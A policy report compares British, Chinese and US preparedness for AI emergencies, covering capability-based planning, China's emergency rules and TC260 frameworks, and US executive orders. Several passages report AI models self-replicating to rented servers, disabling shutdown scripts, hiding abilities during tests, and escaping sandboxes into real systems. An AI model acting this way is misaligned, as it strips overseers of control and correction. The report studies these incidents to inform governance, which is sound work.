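The scenarios also assume that the British government does nothing, so that departments can test whether their own policies would still work in different futures. They are less useful to an official deciding what to buy or whom to train, because each describes a whole society over several years rather than an emergency that begins on a particular day.

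### The 23 response capabilities

Response capabilities are the things a government must be able to do in a crisis. Some are useful in many kinds of emergency. For example, officials who can shelter people after a flood can also do so after an explosion. The British government relies on such overlaps because, as it acknowledges, it cannot predict every emergency.

In 2026 the Cabinet Office assessed 23 response capabilities across government. For the first time it had a dedicated team to challenge the findings, with support from the Government Office for Science. The assessment is internal, so outsiders cannot tell which capabilities did badly. The Cabinet Office says only that it is working on the "systemic findings". A similar exercise for local areas includes evacuation and shelter, flooding, excess deaths, fuel shortages and cyberattacks.

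Mengesha and colleagues call the National Capabilities Assessment Britain's only working route to preparing for a sudden AI crisis. The route may be narrow, because officials measure the 23 capabilities against reasonable worst-case scenarios in the government's planning assumptions. Unless those assumptions include an AI crisis, the assessment can show whether Britain could cope with a power cut caused by an AI system, but not whether anyone could stop the system from causing another.

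Mengesha and colleagues imagine an unreleased model that copies itself out of its developer's computers and onto rented cloud servers. To stop it, someone would have to notice the escape, and one agency would have to take charge, find out which companies own the servers and have the legal power to make them shut the model down. Ministers can make temporary emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which might supply that power, but they would still need to know which companies to order.

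### Planning from capabilities instead of forecasts

Mengesha and colleagues of the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce propose a way to identify the capabilities needed in an AI crisis. Defence planners have long used similar methods. Planners collect very different scenarios, work out what a government would need to do in each, and look for capabilities that help in many of them, without having to judge which scenario is most likely.

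The scenarios fall into four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological threats and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each class the researchers chose three yes-or-no questions, which they call binary axes. For cyberattacks they asked whether someone intends the harm, whether only a few actors have the capability, and whether the AI acts without a person's approval. The three questions have eight possible combinations of answers, and the researchers looked for a scenario to fit each. For loss of control they asked different questions, including whether AI has already begun to improve itself.

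Building scenarios from binary axes helps guard against planners repeatedly imagining the same emergency. Of the 15 scenarios that the US government once used for national planning, 12 involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities. Someone still has to choose the axes, so the method does not remove such bias, but it makes the choice visible.

A capability in this method combines an action with a target, such as containing a model's deployment. For every scenario, the raters first answer three questions, which act as gates:

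- Is the capability applicable, meaning that the scenario creates a need for it?
- Is it deployable, meaning that a competent government could improvise it in time?
- Is it necessary, meaning that the response would fail without it?

They then give two scores from 1 to 3. Effectiveness (E) runs from negligible to a major change in the course of the crisis. Externalities (X) measure the side effects of using the capability, from financial and operational costs alone to severe harm that lasts for years or falls on people who faced little of the original danger.

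A government can apply different decision rules to the resulting table. The "no-regret" rule favours capabilities that help in many scenarios without backfiring. A capability passes in a scenario if it is applicable, E is at least 2 and X is at most 2. Its score is the share of scenarios in which it passes.

The matrix below is invented and much smaller than a real one. Each cell gives E, then X, and a dash means the capability is not applicable.

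| Capability | A model copies itself to rented servers | A group releases an AI-designed virus | AI agents attack hospitals | Officials use AI to seize power | No-regret score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put one agency in charge | 2, 1 (pass) | 2, 1 (pass) | 2, 1 (pass) | 1, 1 (fail) | 3 of 4 |
| Cut off a model's hosting | 3, 2 (pass) | – | 3, 2 (pass) | 2, 3 (fail) | 2 of 4 |
| Make a vaccine quickly | – | 3, 1 (pass) | – | – | 1 of 4 |
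| Shut every large data centre | 3, 3 (fail) | – | 2, 3 (fail) | 2, 3 (fail) | 0 of 4 |

Putting one agency in charge ranks first because it helps a little in almost every scenario. It fails in the last scenario, where the plotters might control the agency. Shutting down every large data centre would stop the runaway model, but this option never passes because hospitals and banks also depend on those centres.

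A government with a different aim can apply a different rule to the same ratings. For example, if it counts only capabilities that change the course of the crisis (E = 3), the single agency drops from 3 of 4 to zero, and cutting off hosting ranks first with 2 of 4.

### What the pilot found

The researchers listed 65 capabilities but had time to rate only 13, each at most twice. They did the rating themselves, without a panel of outside experts. They say the specific ranking is tentative, and the numbers are best read as a demonstration.

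Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries were the two leading capabilities under nearly every rule. The exception was the rule that counts only decisive measures. Under that rule, mobilising institutions passed in 4% of scenarios, while containing a model's deployment rose to 32%, the highest score. Coordination seems to be helpful in most crises but rarely decisive.

Governments generally needed to prepare 12 of the 13 capabilities in advance. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a competent government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, compared with 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyberattacks. The difference is plausible because Britain already has a health security agency and a cyber security centre, but no emergency service for AI systems that escape control.

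Some loss-of-control scenarios needed as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. If this is right, a government with 11 might be little better off than one with none. The number needed could be higher, since the researchers left 52 capabilities unrated.

By contrast, none of the rated capabilities was indispensable for responding to one power-concentration scenario, in which someone wins the race to build human-level AI. The researchers suggest that their list may lack the right capability, or that an emergency response may not be able to solve this problem.

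The ratings are also partly guesses, because no state has yet dealt with most of these crises. The raters assumed a generally competent government and did not examine Britain's existing capabilities. When several scenarios fitted the same combination of answers, they picked the most severe, which may have made improvisation look harder than it would usually be.

### Acting before anyone agrees on the odds

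Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if most rules still rank the options in the same order, a government could act before it agrees on how likely each crisis is. This works in the invented matrix, where putting one agency in charge passes in both scenarios where cutting off hosting passes, and in one more. That option therefore never scores lower than cutting off hosting, whatever probabilities a minister assigns to the four scenarios.

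The choice between hosting and vaccines depends on how likely the minister thinks each scenario is. With all four scenarios counted equally, hosting scores 50% and vaccines 25%. If the minister believes that the virus accounts for 60% of the total probability and the other three scenarios share the rest equally, vaccines score 60% and hosting about 27%. The agency still comes first, with 87%.

The claim holds best for general measures such as naming a lead agency, which also tend to be cheap. It is weaker for specialised measures, which would take most of the money. It also fits poorly with the finding about loss of control, because if the response needs twelve capabilities together, a government that starts with the first two on the no-regret list may achieve little until it has the rest.

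The best argument for ranking emergencies by likelihood is financial. Suppose two emergencies would each cause £10 billion of damage, but one has a 10% chance of happening and the other has a 0.1% chance. A programme that halved the damage would save an average of £500 million in the first case and £5 million in the second. If it cost £50 million, the Treasury should fund it only in the first case. The no-regret rule does not account for this difference, because a capability whose only drawback is its price gets the best score for side effects whether it costs £1 million or £1 billion. Mengesha and colleagues accept that their method gives an order of priority but does not divide up a budget.

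Planners who refuse to estimate likelihoods still influence the results through their choice of scenarios. If every scenario counts equally, adding five more cyberattacks to the library raises the score of every capability that works against cyberattacks. The researchers acknowledge this too. If planners state probabilities explicitly, outside experts can at least see and dispute them.

But this calculation depends on the estimated probability of an emergency, and expert forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by orders of magnitude. If one adviser puts the chance of an AI emergency at 0.1% and another at 10%, the £50 million programme is a waste of money on the first estimate but a bargain on the second. The Treasury can use this method to rank floods and power cuts with some confidence. For AI, it would have to decide which adviser to believe, or pay for some protection without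 knowing who is right.

The government can take the cheapest steps before that decision is made. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each class of AI crisis and checking in advance whether officials have working contacts at the laboratories, the companies that deploy and supply AI, and allied regulators. They also found that nobody in the British government was responsible for working out which AI capabilities the departments collectively need. Burnham's new Cabinet committee on AI could give someone that job.

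## China: AI in the national emergency system

The Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, added AI to the national emergency plan in February 2025. They put "artificial intelligence security" alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases on a list of dangers that need "mass monitoring and prevention" (Zhang, Kodama et al., *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026). More than a year later, the British government published a risk register that still treated AI as a slow-moving trend.

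They conclude that the authorities are seriously considering the possibility of AI disasters as destructive as major natural disasters. A single entry on a list is weak evidence of that. The entry gives officials a reason to watch for AI incidents, but it doesn't describe what one would look like or specify who could order a company to shut down a model.

### One Plan, Three Systems

Since the early 2000s, China has organised its emergency management under the heading "One Plan, Three Systems". The plan is a set of plans, from the national one down to those of ministries and local governments. The three systems are the institutions that take charge in an emergency, the procedures they follow and the laws that give them their powers. The main law, the Emergency Response Law, divides the work into four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for early signs and issuing warnings,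 responding and rescuing people, and rebuilding. Officials have followed these phases for natural disasters, severe accidents and public health emergencies.

The industry ministry (MIIT), for example, applies the law through its trial plan for data security incidents, *工业和信息化领域数据安全事件应急预案（试行）*. Under the plan, officials sort incidents into four levels according to the damage to national security, companies' systems, production and the economy. A leading group inside the ministry takes command, and each company is responsible for the security of the data it handles.

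Because these levels measure only damage, Chinese officials can write a plan for an AI incident without the probability estimate that British planners need. But the levels don't help them decide how to divide spending between preparing for AI incidents and preparing for floods.

AI entered this system quickly. In September 2024 an international group of scientists called on governments to set up institutions for AI emergency preparedness. One of them was Xue Lan, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance. A standards committee published a draft emergency guide that December, and the new national plan followed in February 2025. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the party's top leadership, that China should build systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. At least one of the scientists had a direct route to the government,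 but this sequence doesn't prove that they persuaded anyone.

### Who acts in an AI incident

The detailed procedures come from TC260, a standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet and AI regulator. In September 2025, TC260 adopted an emergency guide for generative AI services. The guide has four phases that largely follow the Emergency Response Law, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*. The company running the service does most of the work in each phase.

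To prepare, the company writes plans for different types and levels of incident, and sets up a response team that it trains and drills. In the monitoring phase, it tracks user inputs, model outputs and system traffic, with automatic alerts for anything abnormal.

When an incident occurs, the company's response team grades it by the importance of the affected services and data, the business losses and the harm to society, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* (2025), a newsletter from a social enterprise that works on AI safety. Level 1 is the most serious and includes AI misinformation on a scale that threatens national security. A mass leak of sensitive personal data would be Level 2. The team then activates the plan for that level and contains the damage, for instance by suspending the service or retraining the model. The company is supposed to report incidents at Levels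 1 to 3 to the authorities immediately, while Level 4 incidents go through routine reporting. In the last phase, the company audits its response, runs simulations and updates its plans.

The company grades its own incident, so it also decides how quickly regulators hear about it. A manager can gain time by marking a Level 3 incident as Level 4, and has an obvious commercial reason to do so.

The guide is also narrower than the national plan's language suggests. LexisNexis' *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025) explains that TC260 took the guide's categories from an existing cybersecurity standard. These categories mainly cover illegal content, data breaches and cyberattacks. Concordia AI found brief references to AI-driven cyberattacks but nothing on other dangerous misuse or on loss of control. If a model copied itself to rented servers, the copies would keep running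 even if its developer suspended its own service.

Still, Concordia AI expects the response teams and reporting channels to be useful in a more serious emergency. China is also taking its approach abroad. In August 2026, its industry ministry submitted a text on managing generative AI incidents to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications (ITU, *2nd Revised baseline text for X.sim-genAI*, 2026).

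OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, gave the Chinese authorities a small practical test in early 2026, when it spread rapidly through technology companies and local governments. In February the industry ministry's vulnerability database warned that attackers could take over the agent. In March the national computer emergency team, CNCERT, warned that the agent might misunderstand its user and delete emails or important production data. Central regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies. An industry alliance advised organisations to monitor the agent in real time and shut it down if it behaved abnormally.

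Zhang and colleagues note that these measures resemble parts of the emergency system. The regulators acted within weeks, but they were dealing with software that people had installed openly in state-controlled organisations. Finding a model that has escaped would be much harder.

### Loss of control in the safety framework

TC260 covers the more extreme dangers in a separate document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, which it has updated every September since 2024. In the first version, it did not rule out that a future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. In Framework 2.0, published in 2025, it added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). It also made preventing loss of control one of the framework's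 principles. According to an expert commentary on the CAC's website, this principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

Framework 2.0 also covers misuse. Zhang and colleagues report that TC260 warned of losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, which models absorb in training along with ordinary science. TC260 also recognised that people could misuse open-source models. It proposed grading a system's risk by where and how widely people use it and how intelligent it is, and using that grade to decide how strictly to treat the system.

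The third edition of TC260's framework, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published on 14 September, no longer treats much of this as hypothetical. It says that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and calls for vigilance over whether the speed and direction of this improvement could exceed what humans can foresee and control. It also describes reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, hid their abilities when they recognised a test, or broke out of a test environment and into real systems to get a better score. The last description fits an incident in July 2026, when escaped OpenAI agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face.

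AISI's directors described much the same worries to the British prime minister two months later. TC260 calls for laws, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. Xi had asked for something close to this 17 months earlier, which suggests that much of the system did not yet exist. TC260 also calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority", which leaves regulators to decide what happens when safety would slow it down.

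### What binds a developer

The framework itself binds nobody. China does have binding rules on AI, but they mostly concern other risks:

| Document | Legal status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures for generative AI, 2023 | Binding | Providers whose services could influence public opinion must register and pass a security assessment before release |
| Basic Security Requirements, April 2025 | Recommended standard, which gives criteria for the assessment | 31 risks, in areas such as content, discrimination, commercial fairness and reliability |
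| Emergency response guide, September 2025 | Guidance | Incidents at generative AI services |
| Cybersecurity Law, revised October 2025 | Binding, but the new AI article adds no duties for developers | State support for AI and better monitoring of its risks |
| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Joint guidelines from regulators | Developers should be able to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour |
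| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Guidance | A wide range of risks, including loss of control |

Unlike Britain, China therefore requires a check before a company offers a model to the public. But the assessors look mainly for prohibited content, such as output that conflicts with "core socialist values". A February 2024 draft of the Basic Security Requirements told developers to pay close attention to long-term risks, including AI that copies itself, writes malware or helps make biological or chemical weapons. Zhang and colleagues treat that draft as a precedent for tests that the final standard does not require.

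Enforcement is also uncertain. In a note to its translation of *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, the American research centre CSET doubts whether the authorities can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

The difference between guidance and law may matter less in China than in Britain. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, whose work Zhang and colleagues cite, describes the Chinese state as policymaker, investor, supplier, customer and regulator all at once. A company that depends on the government in so many ways has good reason to follow its advice. But these roles also give the government a financial interest in the companies it is supposed to regulate.

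China still has no general AI law. The 2025 plans of the government and the legislature mentioned AI legislation but did not prioritize it, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* (2025). In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, a senior foreign ministry official, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up its research into a broader law. Judging by the headlines of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, by October experts had produced drafts and the government had introduced new export controls on AI, which will not end open-weight releases.

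### A proposal to test for catastrophe before release

Zhang and colleagues propose filling the gap with frontier safety policies, in which a developer commits in advance to particular safeguards if its model reaches a particular dangerous capability. For example, a company might commit to restricting access and protecting the model's parameters from theft if the model could give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. The company then tests the model at set intervals to see how close it is to that threshold.

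This would fit into the first two phases of the Emergency Response Law. Choosing thresholds and safeguards is preparation, and repeated testing is monitoring. The researchers focus more on preventing an emergency than on managing one, and compare their approach to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

Chinese rules require assessments, monitoring and incident reports, but the assessments are not designed for catastrophic risks. Voluntary action has not made up for this. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments in December 2024, and five more joined an updated version in July 2025. Yet only three of thirteen developers in a Concordia AI survey had published results of risk evaluations. Three Chinese companies had promised at the Seoul AI summit in 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and none had done so. Eight of the twenty companies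 that signed in Seoul broke the same promise, so the problem is not limited to Chinese companies.

The main proposal is to change the registration that companies already need:

- A developer would have to maintain a frontier safety policy with several thresholds beyond its current model's abilities, and state which safeguards it would add at each.
- The model would have to pass tests for dangerous capabilities as well as for the 31 existing risks. Regulators could use a set of tests that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has already developed.
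- The legislature could later write both duties into an AI law.

For monitoring, Zhang and colleagues also suggest that cloud companies watch their servers for signs that a model is copying itself. In the response phase, those companies could cut off the computing power the model needs to spread. After an incident, investigators would look for causes without assigning blame, so that staff speak honestly.

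The proposal is practical because it would extend a registration procedure that regulators already run. However, registration applies when a company offers a service to the public, and Chinese regulation largely exempts scientific research and open-source releases, according to an article in *Science* by Chinese legal and industry experts that Concordia AI summarised. A developer could therefore use a dangerous model internally, or publish its parameters, without the new tests applying.

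Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that a threshold only helps with dangers that someone has foreseen and can measure. Companies may report too little when they audit themselves, and they may change their policies. In February 2026, for example, the American developer Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The researchers see this as a reason to put such commitments into law.

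### Who writes the rules

The CAC prefers to work through TC260 and has not rushed to issue new binding rules since those on generative AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Standards are quicker to change than laws, so TC260 can revise its framework every year. For Framework 3.0, TC260 brought together companies and research institutes, including the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, under the CAC's guidance (Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026)).

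In January 2026 TC260 published *人工智能应用安全指引 总则*, a draft guide to using AI safely. The 22 organisations listed as drafters are a fairly narrow group. They include data centres run by the emergency management and health authorities, two state banks, research laboratories and companies such as Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and Xiaomi. None is a consumer group or an independent charity.

Outside this circle, academics have had mixed success in influencing policy. Xue Lan's work on "agile governance" helped to establish the idea that regulators should match their tools to the type of risk, and officials now use similar language. But Geopolitechs finds that much of the academic debate has little influence on policy. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, gives a more favourable account in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*. He describes various groups raising AI safety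 and gaining some attention from the leadership, which has put it on the agenda but has not settled on a position.

The public can comment on drafts, but sometimes only briefly. TC260 accepted comments on its emergency guide for two weeks, from 18 to 31 December 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security*. That is enough time for a company with a legal department, but few ordinary people would hear of the draft before the comment period ended.

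Specialists can publicly disagree with official policy, within limits. A senior legal scholar has called for a comprehensive AI law to be fast-tracked and for the central government to have the power to pause AI development that threatens human existence (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*). The experts writing in *Science*, including a DeepSeek employee, wanted more caution with frontier models and more evidence from Chinese developers. These critics ask the state to do more. Arguing that the state has prepared badly or might itself abuse AI is riskier, because the CAC also censors the Chinese internet. A Chinese critic who wanted to publish ten gaps in the government's policy, as a British parliamentary committee can, would need the tolerance of the regulator responsible for them.

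### China's AI safety body

In February 2025, leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at the AI Action Summit in France (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025)). It is China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, but it does not seem to be a single laboratory like Britain's AISI. Its best-known publication is the updated set of company commitments from July 2025, in which developers promised to strengthen their assessment of misuse in "frontier fields".

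The association has no public budget to compare with AISI's, and the main published Chinese tests come from other organisations. In 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-linked research institute, tested 15 code-writing models from three Chinese developers and judged two high-risk. One of its concerns was how often people without expertise could get complete attack code. The Shanghai AI Laboratory put 21 models in situations where copying themselves might seem useful, such as a sudden rise in demand for their service. More than half showed a tendency to replicate without control.

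Concordia AI runs its own monitoring platform and reported in August 2026 that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold. The same month, the foreign tester AISI found that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had bypassed the sandbox meant to isolate it during testing.

China therefore has researchers who can test for loss of control, but it is less clear that anyone must act on their findings. AISI at least has regular access to unreleased models and reports to the government. There is no public evidence that the Chinese association has similar access or reports to its government.

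### Talks with the United States

Chinese and American officials held their first dialogue on AI risks in May 2024. Later that year, the two governments agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons, but they held no further formal talks on AI risk for two years. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a new dialogue when Trump visited China in May 2026, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026).

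The two sides described its purpose differently. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists. China's ambassador in Washington suggested a wider discussion of safety and urged both countries to "check brakes before setting off". Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping agreement unrealistic and proposed narrower steps, including joint exercises and a way to communicate about incidents. One reason she gave was that a government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack.

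Xi and Trump adopted that last idea at their summit in September, agreeing on a channel for communicating about AI incidents (*US, China agree on AI incident channel*, 2026). They also set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). It is unclear whether that meeting took place. China described the talks more cautiously, saying that the countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026).

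Mutual suspicion could easily undo this. Less than two weeks before the summit, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model as serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. Euronews reported that in November Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (*Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

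Even with goodwill, the talks need officials who can assess models, agree on thresholds and follow up on decisions. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without them, the leaders' support creates "a channel rather than a process". Beijing can also pass on only what it knows, and under TC260's guide it would usually learn of an incident from the company responsible, after that company had decided how serious it was.

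## The United States: executive orders, a testing centre and a voluntary accord

Most of the companies that the British and Chinese governments worry about are American, so the US government has more influence over frontier AI than any other. It can negotiate directly with developers, buy from them and pressure them. President Donald Trump has used this influence through executive orders, which direct federal agencies, and through voluntary agreements with companies. Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI.

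### Ten thousand comments and an Action Plan

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump rescinded Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their safety tests. The next month, the White House science office asked the public what an AI Action Plan should contain. It received more than 10,000 comments by the 15 March deadline, from AI companies, trade associations, universities and many individuals.

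Anyone could respond to the consultation, so the total does not show what the country as a whole wanted. It is also hard to tell what officials took from the responses. OpenAI asked for protection from state AI laws, and under the plan, agencies were to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding, but the White House may have wanted this anyway. The plan did not settle the copyright dispute between OpenAI and Google, which wanted freedom to train on protected work, and actors and musicians, who asked the government to defend copyright.

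The White House published America's AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan makes 103 recommendations under the headings of innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security, according to *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) from the Wilson Center, an American research institute. The plan's stated aim was to win a race for global dominance in AI, but it also included some preparedness measures, such as testing frontier models for national security risks, planning for AI incidents and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

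Agencies have since responded with model evaluations, standards, grants and requests for information, according to the Wilson Center. But most of the plan was about building and selling AI, so an agency could carry out many of its recommendations without making the country better prepared for an accident.

The House Science Committee held a hearing on the plan in January 2026. The hearing charter, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), lists one witness, Michael Kratsios, who directs the science office that had gathered the comments. Members wanted his testimony partly to inform a bill to renew the National AI Initiative Act, which coordinates federal AI research.

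### The testing centre

The federal body that tests frontier models began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. It belongs to the Commerce Department and grew out of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a few months after Britain dropped "safety" from its own institute's name. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

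The centre gets access to models through voluntary agreements, as AISI does in Britain. Anthropic and OpenAI signed first, in 2024, and agreed to provide major new models before and after release. In May 2026 the Commerce Department added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Meta was in neither group. Sources at the leading companies told Axios that the companies were cooperating with the White House partly to avoid harsher measures.

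The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the first two agreements did not require the centre to publish anything about its testing. The public has learned more about Chinese models. In autumn 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American reference models. This finding is useful to a company choosing a model, but the public can't use it to judge whether an unreleased American model is dangerous.

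Funding has been a weakness from the start. In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for the institute, while Britain had started its programme with £100 million. A body that small can test a few models well, but it would struggle to test every major release with the large computing budgets that AISI now considers necessary.

The centre's independence came into question in November 2026. *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press investigation carried by PBS News, reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department.

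A president needs to hear quickly about a dangerous model, which is a good reason for such an arrangement. AISI also works inside a government department and warns ministers directly. But this White House has staked a great deal on the success of American AI, and officials who see a bad result early could delay or soften it. Because the reporting line is informal, Congress would have trouble finding out whether they had. The centre would reduce this risk by publishing its findings on American models, as it did with its findings on DeepSeek.

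### The order of 2 June 2026

In spring 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model showed how quickly AI could find weaknesses in software. Trump's advisers prepared an order that would have given the government up to 90 days to review an advanced model before its release. Several companies planned to send executives to a signing ceremony on 21 May, but Trump cancelled it. He said the United States was leading China and he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", as Newsday reported. On 2 June he signed a different version, without a ceremony, with a 30-day review period (Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026)).

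The final text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a review process. Agencies first develop classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. A developer can then ask whether a model it is still building is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence and protects military networks, decides after consulting other officials.

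If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps choose these partners, who can use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before criminals have anything similar. The public release comes after that, so agencies may in practice have more than 30 days before everyone can use the model.

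Unlike Britain, which has not decided how much risk a model may carry, the United States has a threshold under this order, but it is secret. Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to train a model to score just below the threshold, and it keeps attackers from learning what the NSA considers possible. But it also prevents anyone outside the government from judging whether the threshold is sensible.

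The threshold covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify, nor would one whose main danger was that it resisted correction. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift towards security and away from the safety concerns of Biden's order, such as whether a model's behaviour matches human values.

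Trump also ruled out making the review mandatory, and the order bars officials from treating it as authority to create a licence or permit for releasing a model. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) described the order as a way to put off the decision on rules for the most advanced models. According to the Congressional Research Service, the review could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or 30 days is too short to find the problem.

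The order is stronger on defence, where the president can instruct his own agencies. He gave them 30 days to better protect military and civilian government networks. The Treasury was to set up a clearinghouse with industry to find software vulnerabilities, confirm them and decide which to fix first. Rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which can rarely afford security teams, were to get help with defensive tools and, where appropriate, access to the most capable models. Prosecutors were to prioritise cases in which someone used AI to break into a computer.

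These measures help hospitals and banks whichever model an attacker uses, including an open-weight model from abroad. But Trump provided no new money for the measures, so agencies must use what Congress has already given them, and the Treasury had not asked for specific funding for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Service also warns that a federal system holding details of unreleased models and unrepaired vulnerabilities would attract attackers.

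Three days later Trump signed a memorandum telling the national security agencies to make the best commercial models widely available to their staff. The agencies had until October to create a programme with AI companies for sharing intelligence on threats and jointly attacking models to find their flaws (Axios' *AI+ Government*). They also had 120 days to change their purchasing so they could quickly adopt models from several suppliers. An agency that depends on a company's models may find it harder to be strict with that company.

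### How voluntary is voluntary?

The administration has used compulsion in individual cases. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. In September, the administration's request to developers cut AISI off from new models for 17 days.

These episodes weaken the common criticism that the US government can do nothing if a company refuses a request. A developer that wants federal contracts, export permissions and the president's goodwill has good reasons to comply. Chinese developers follow non-binding guidance for similar reasons.

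Informal pressure is still a poor substitute for law. Under a statute, a company knows in advance what it must do and can challenge decisions in court, and the public can see whether officials treat companies they dislike more harshly. Pressure from the White House offers none of these protections. It also depends on who is president, and a company that is unpopular in Washington may face scrutiny that an equally risky competitor escapes.

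### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 six executives joined Trump at the White House to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They were Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, xAI's Elon Musk and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft, which had agreed to federal testing in May, was not among them. That day Trump also signed an order telling federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

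Anthropic had by then reported four cases of its Claude models getting out of a test environment onto the internet and entering other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents in which models went beyond their tests. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, called these incidents the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far.

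The text itself has the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and fills about a page. The companies commit to four layers of controls and audits, whose wording appears in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026):

1. **Internal controls.** Each company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training and after deployment. It looks at cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
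2. **An internal check.** A team inside the company confirms that the controls work as intended and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. **An external audit.** The company brings in an independent auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls.
4. **Board oversight.** An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams and auditors and ensures that the company deals with what they have found.

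The first layer is broader than the June order because it covers biological and chemical threats and the model's own behaviour. It also applies during training, a stage that the House of Commons committee found too weakly controlled in Britain. But each company decides what counts as a robust control, and the companies did not agree on a level of danger at which they would stop training a model or keep it off the market.

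The external audit could add the most, because outsiders must now largely trust what developers report about their internal systems. Its value depends on who chooses the auditor. If the company chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient in order to be hired again. Congress addressed the same problem in financial auditing after the Enron scandal by creating a public body to inspect the firms that audit listed companies, but the accord has no equivalent. The auditor also reports to the company's board, so the government and the public may never see the findings.

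The fourth layer relies on directors who can stand up to management. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes and can replace directors who obstruct him.

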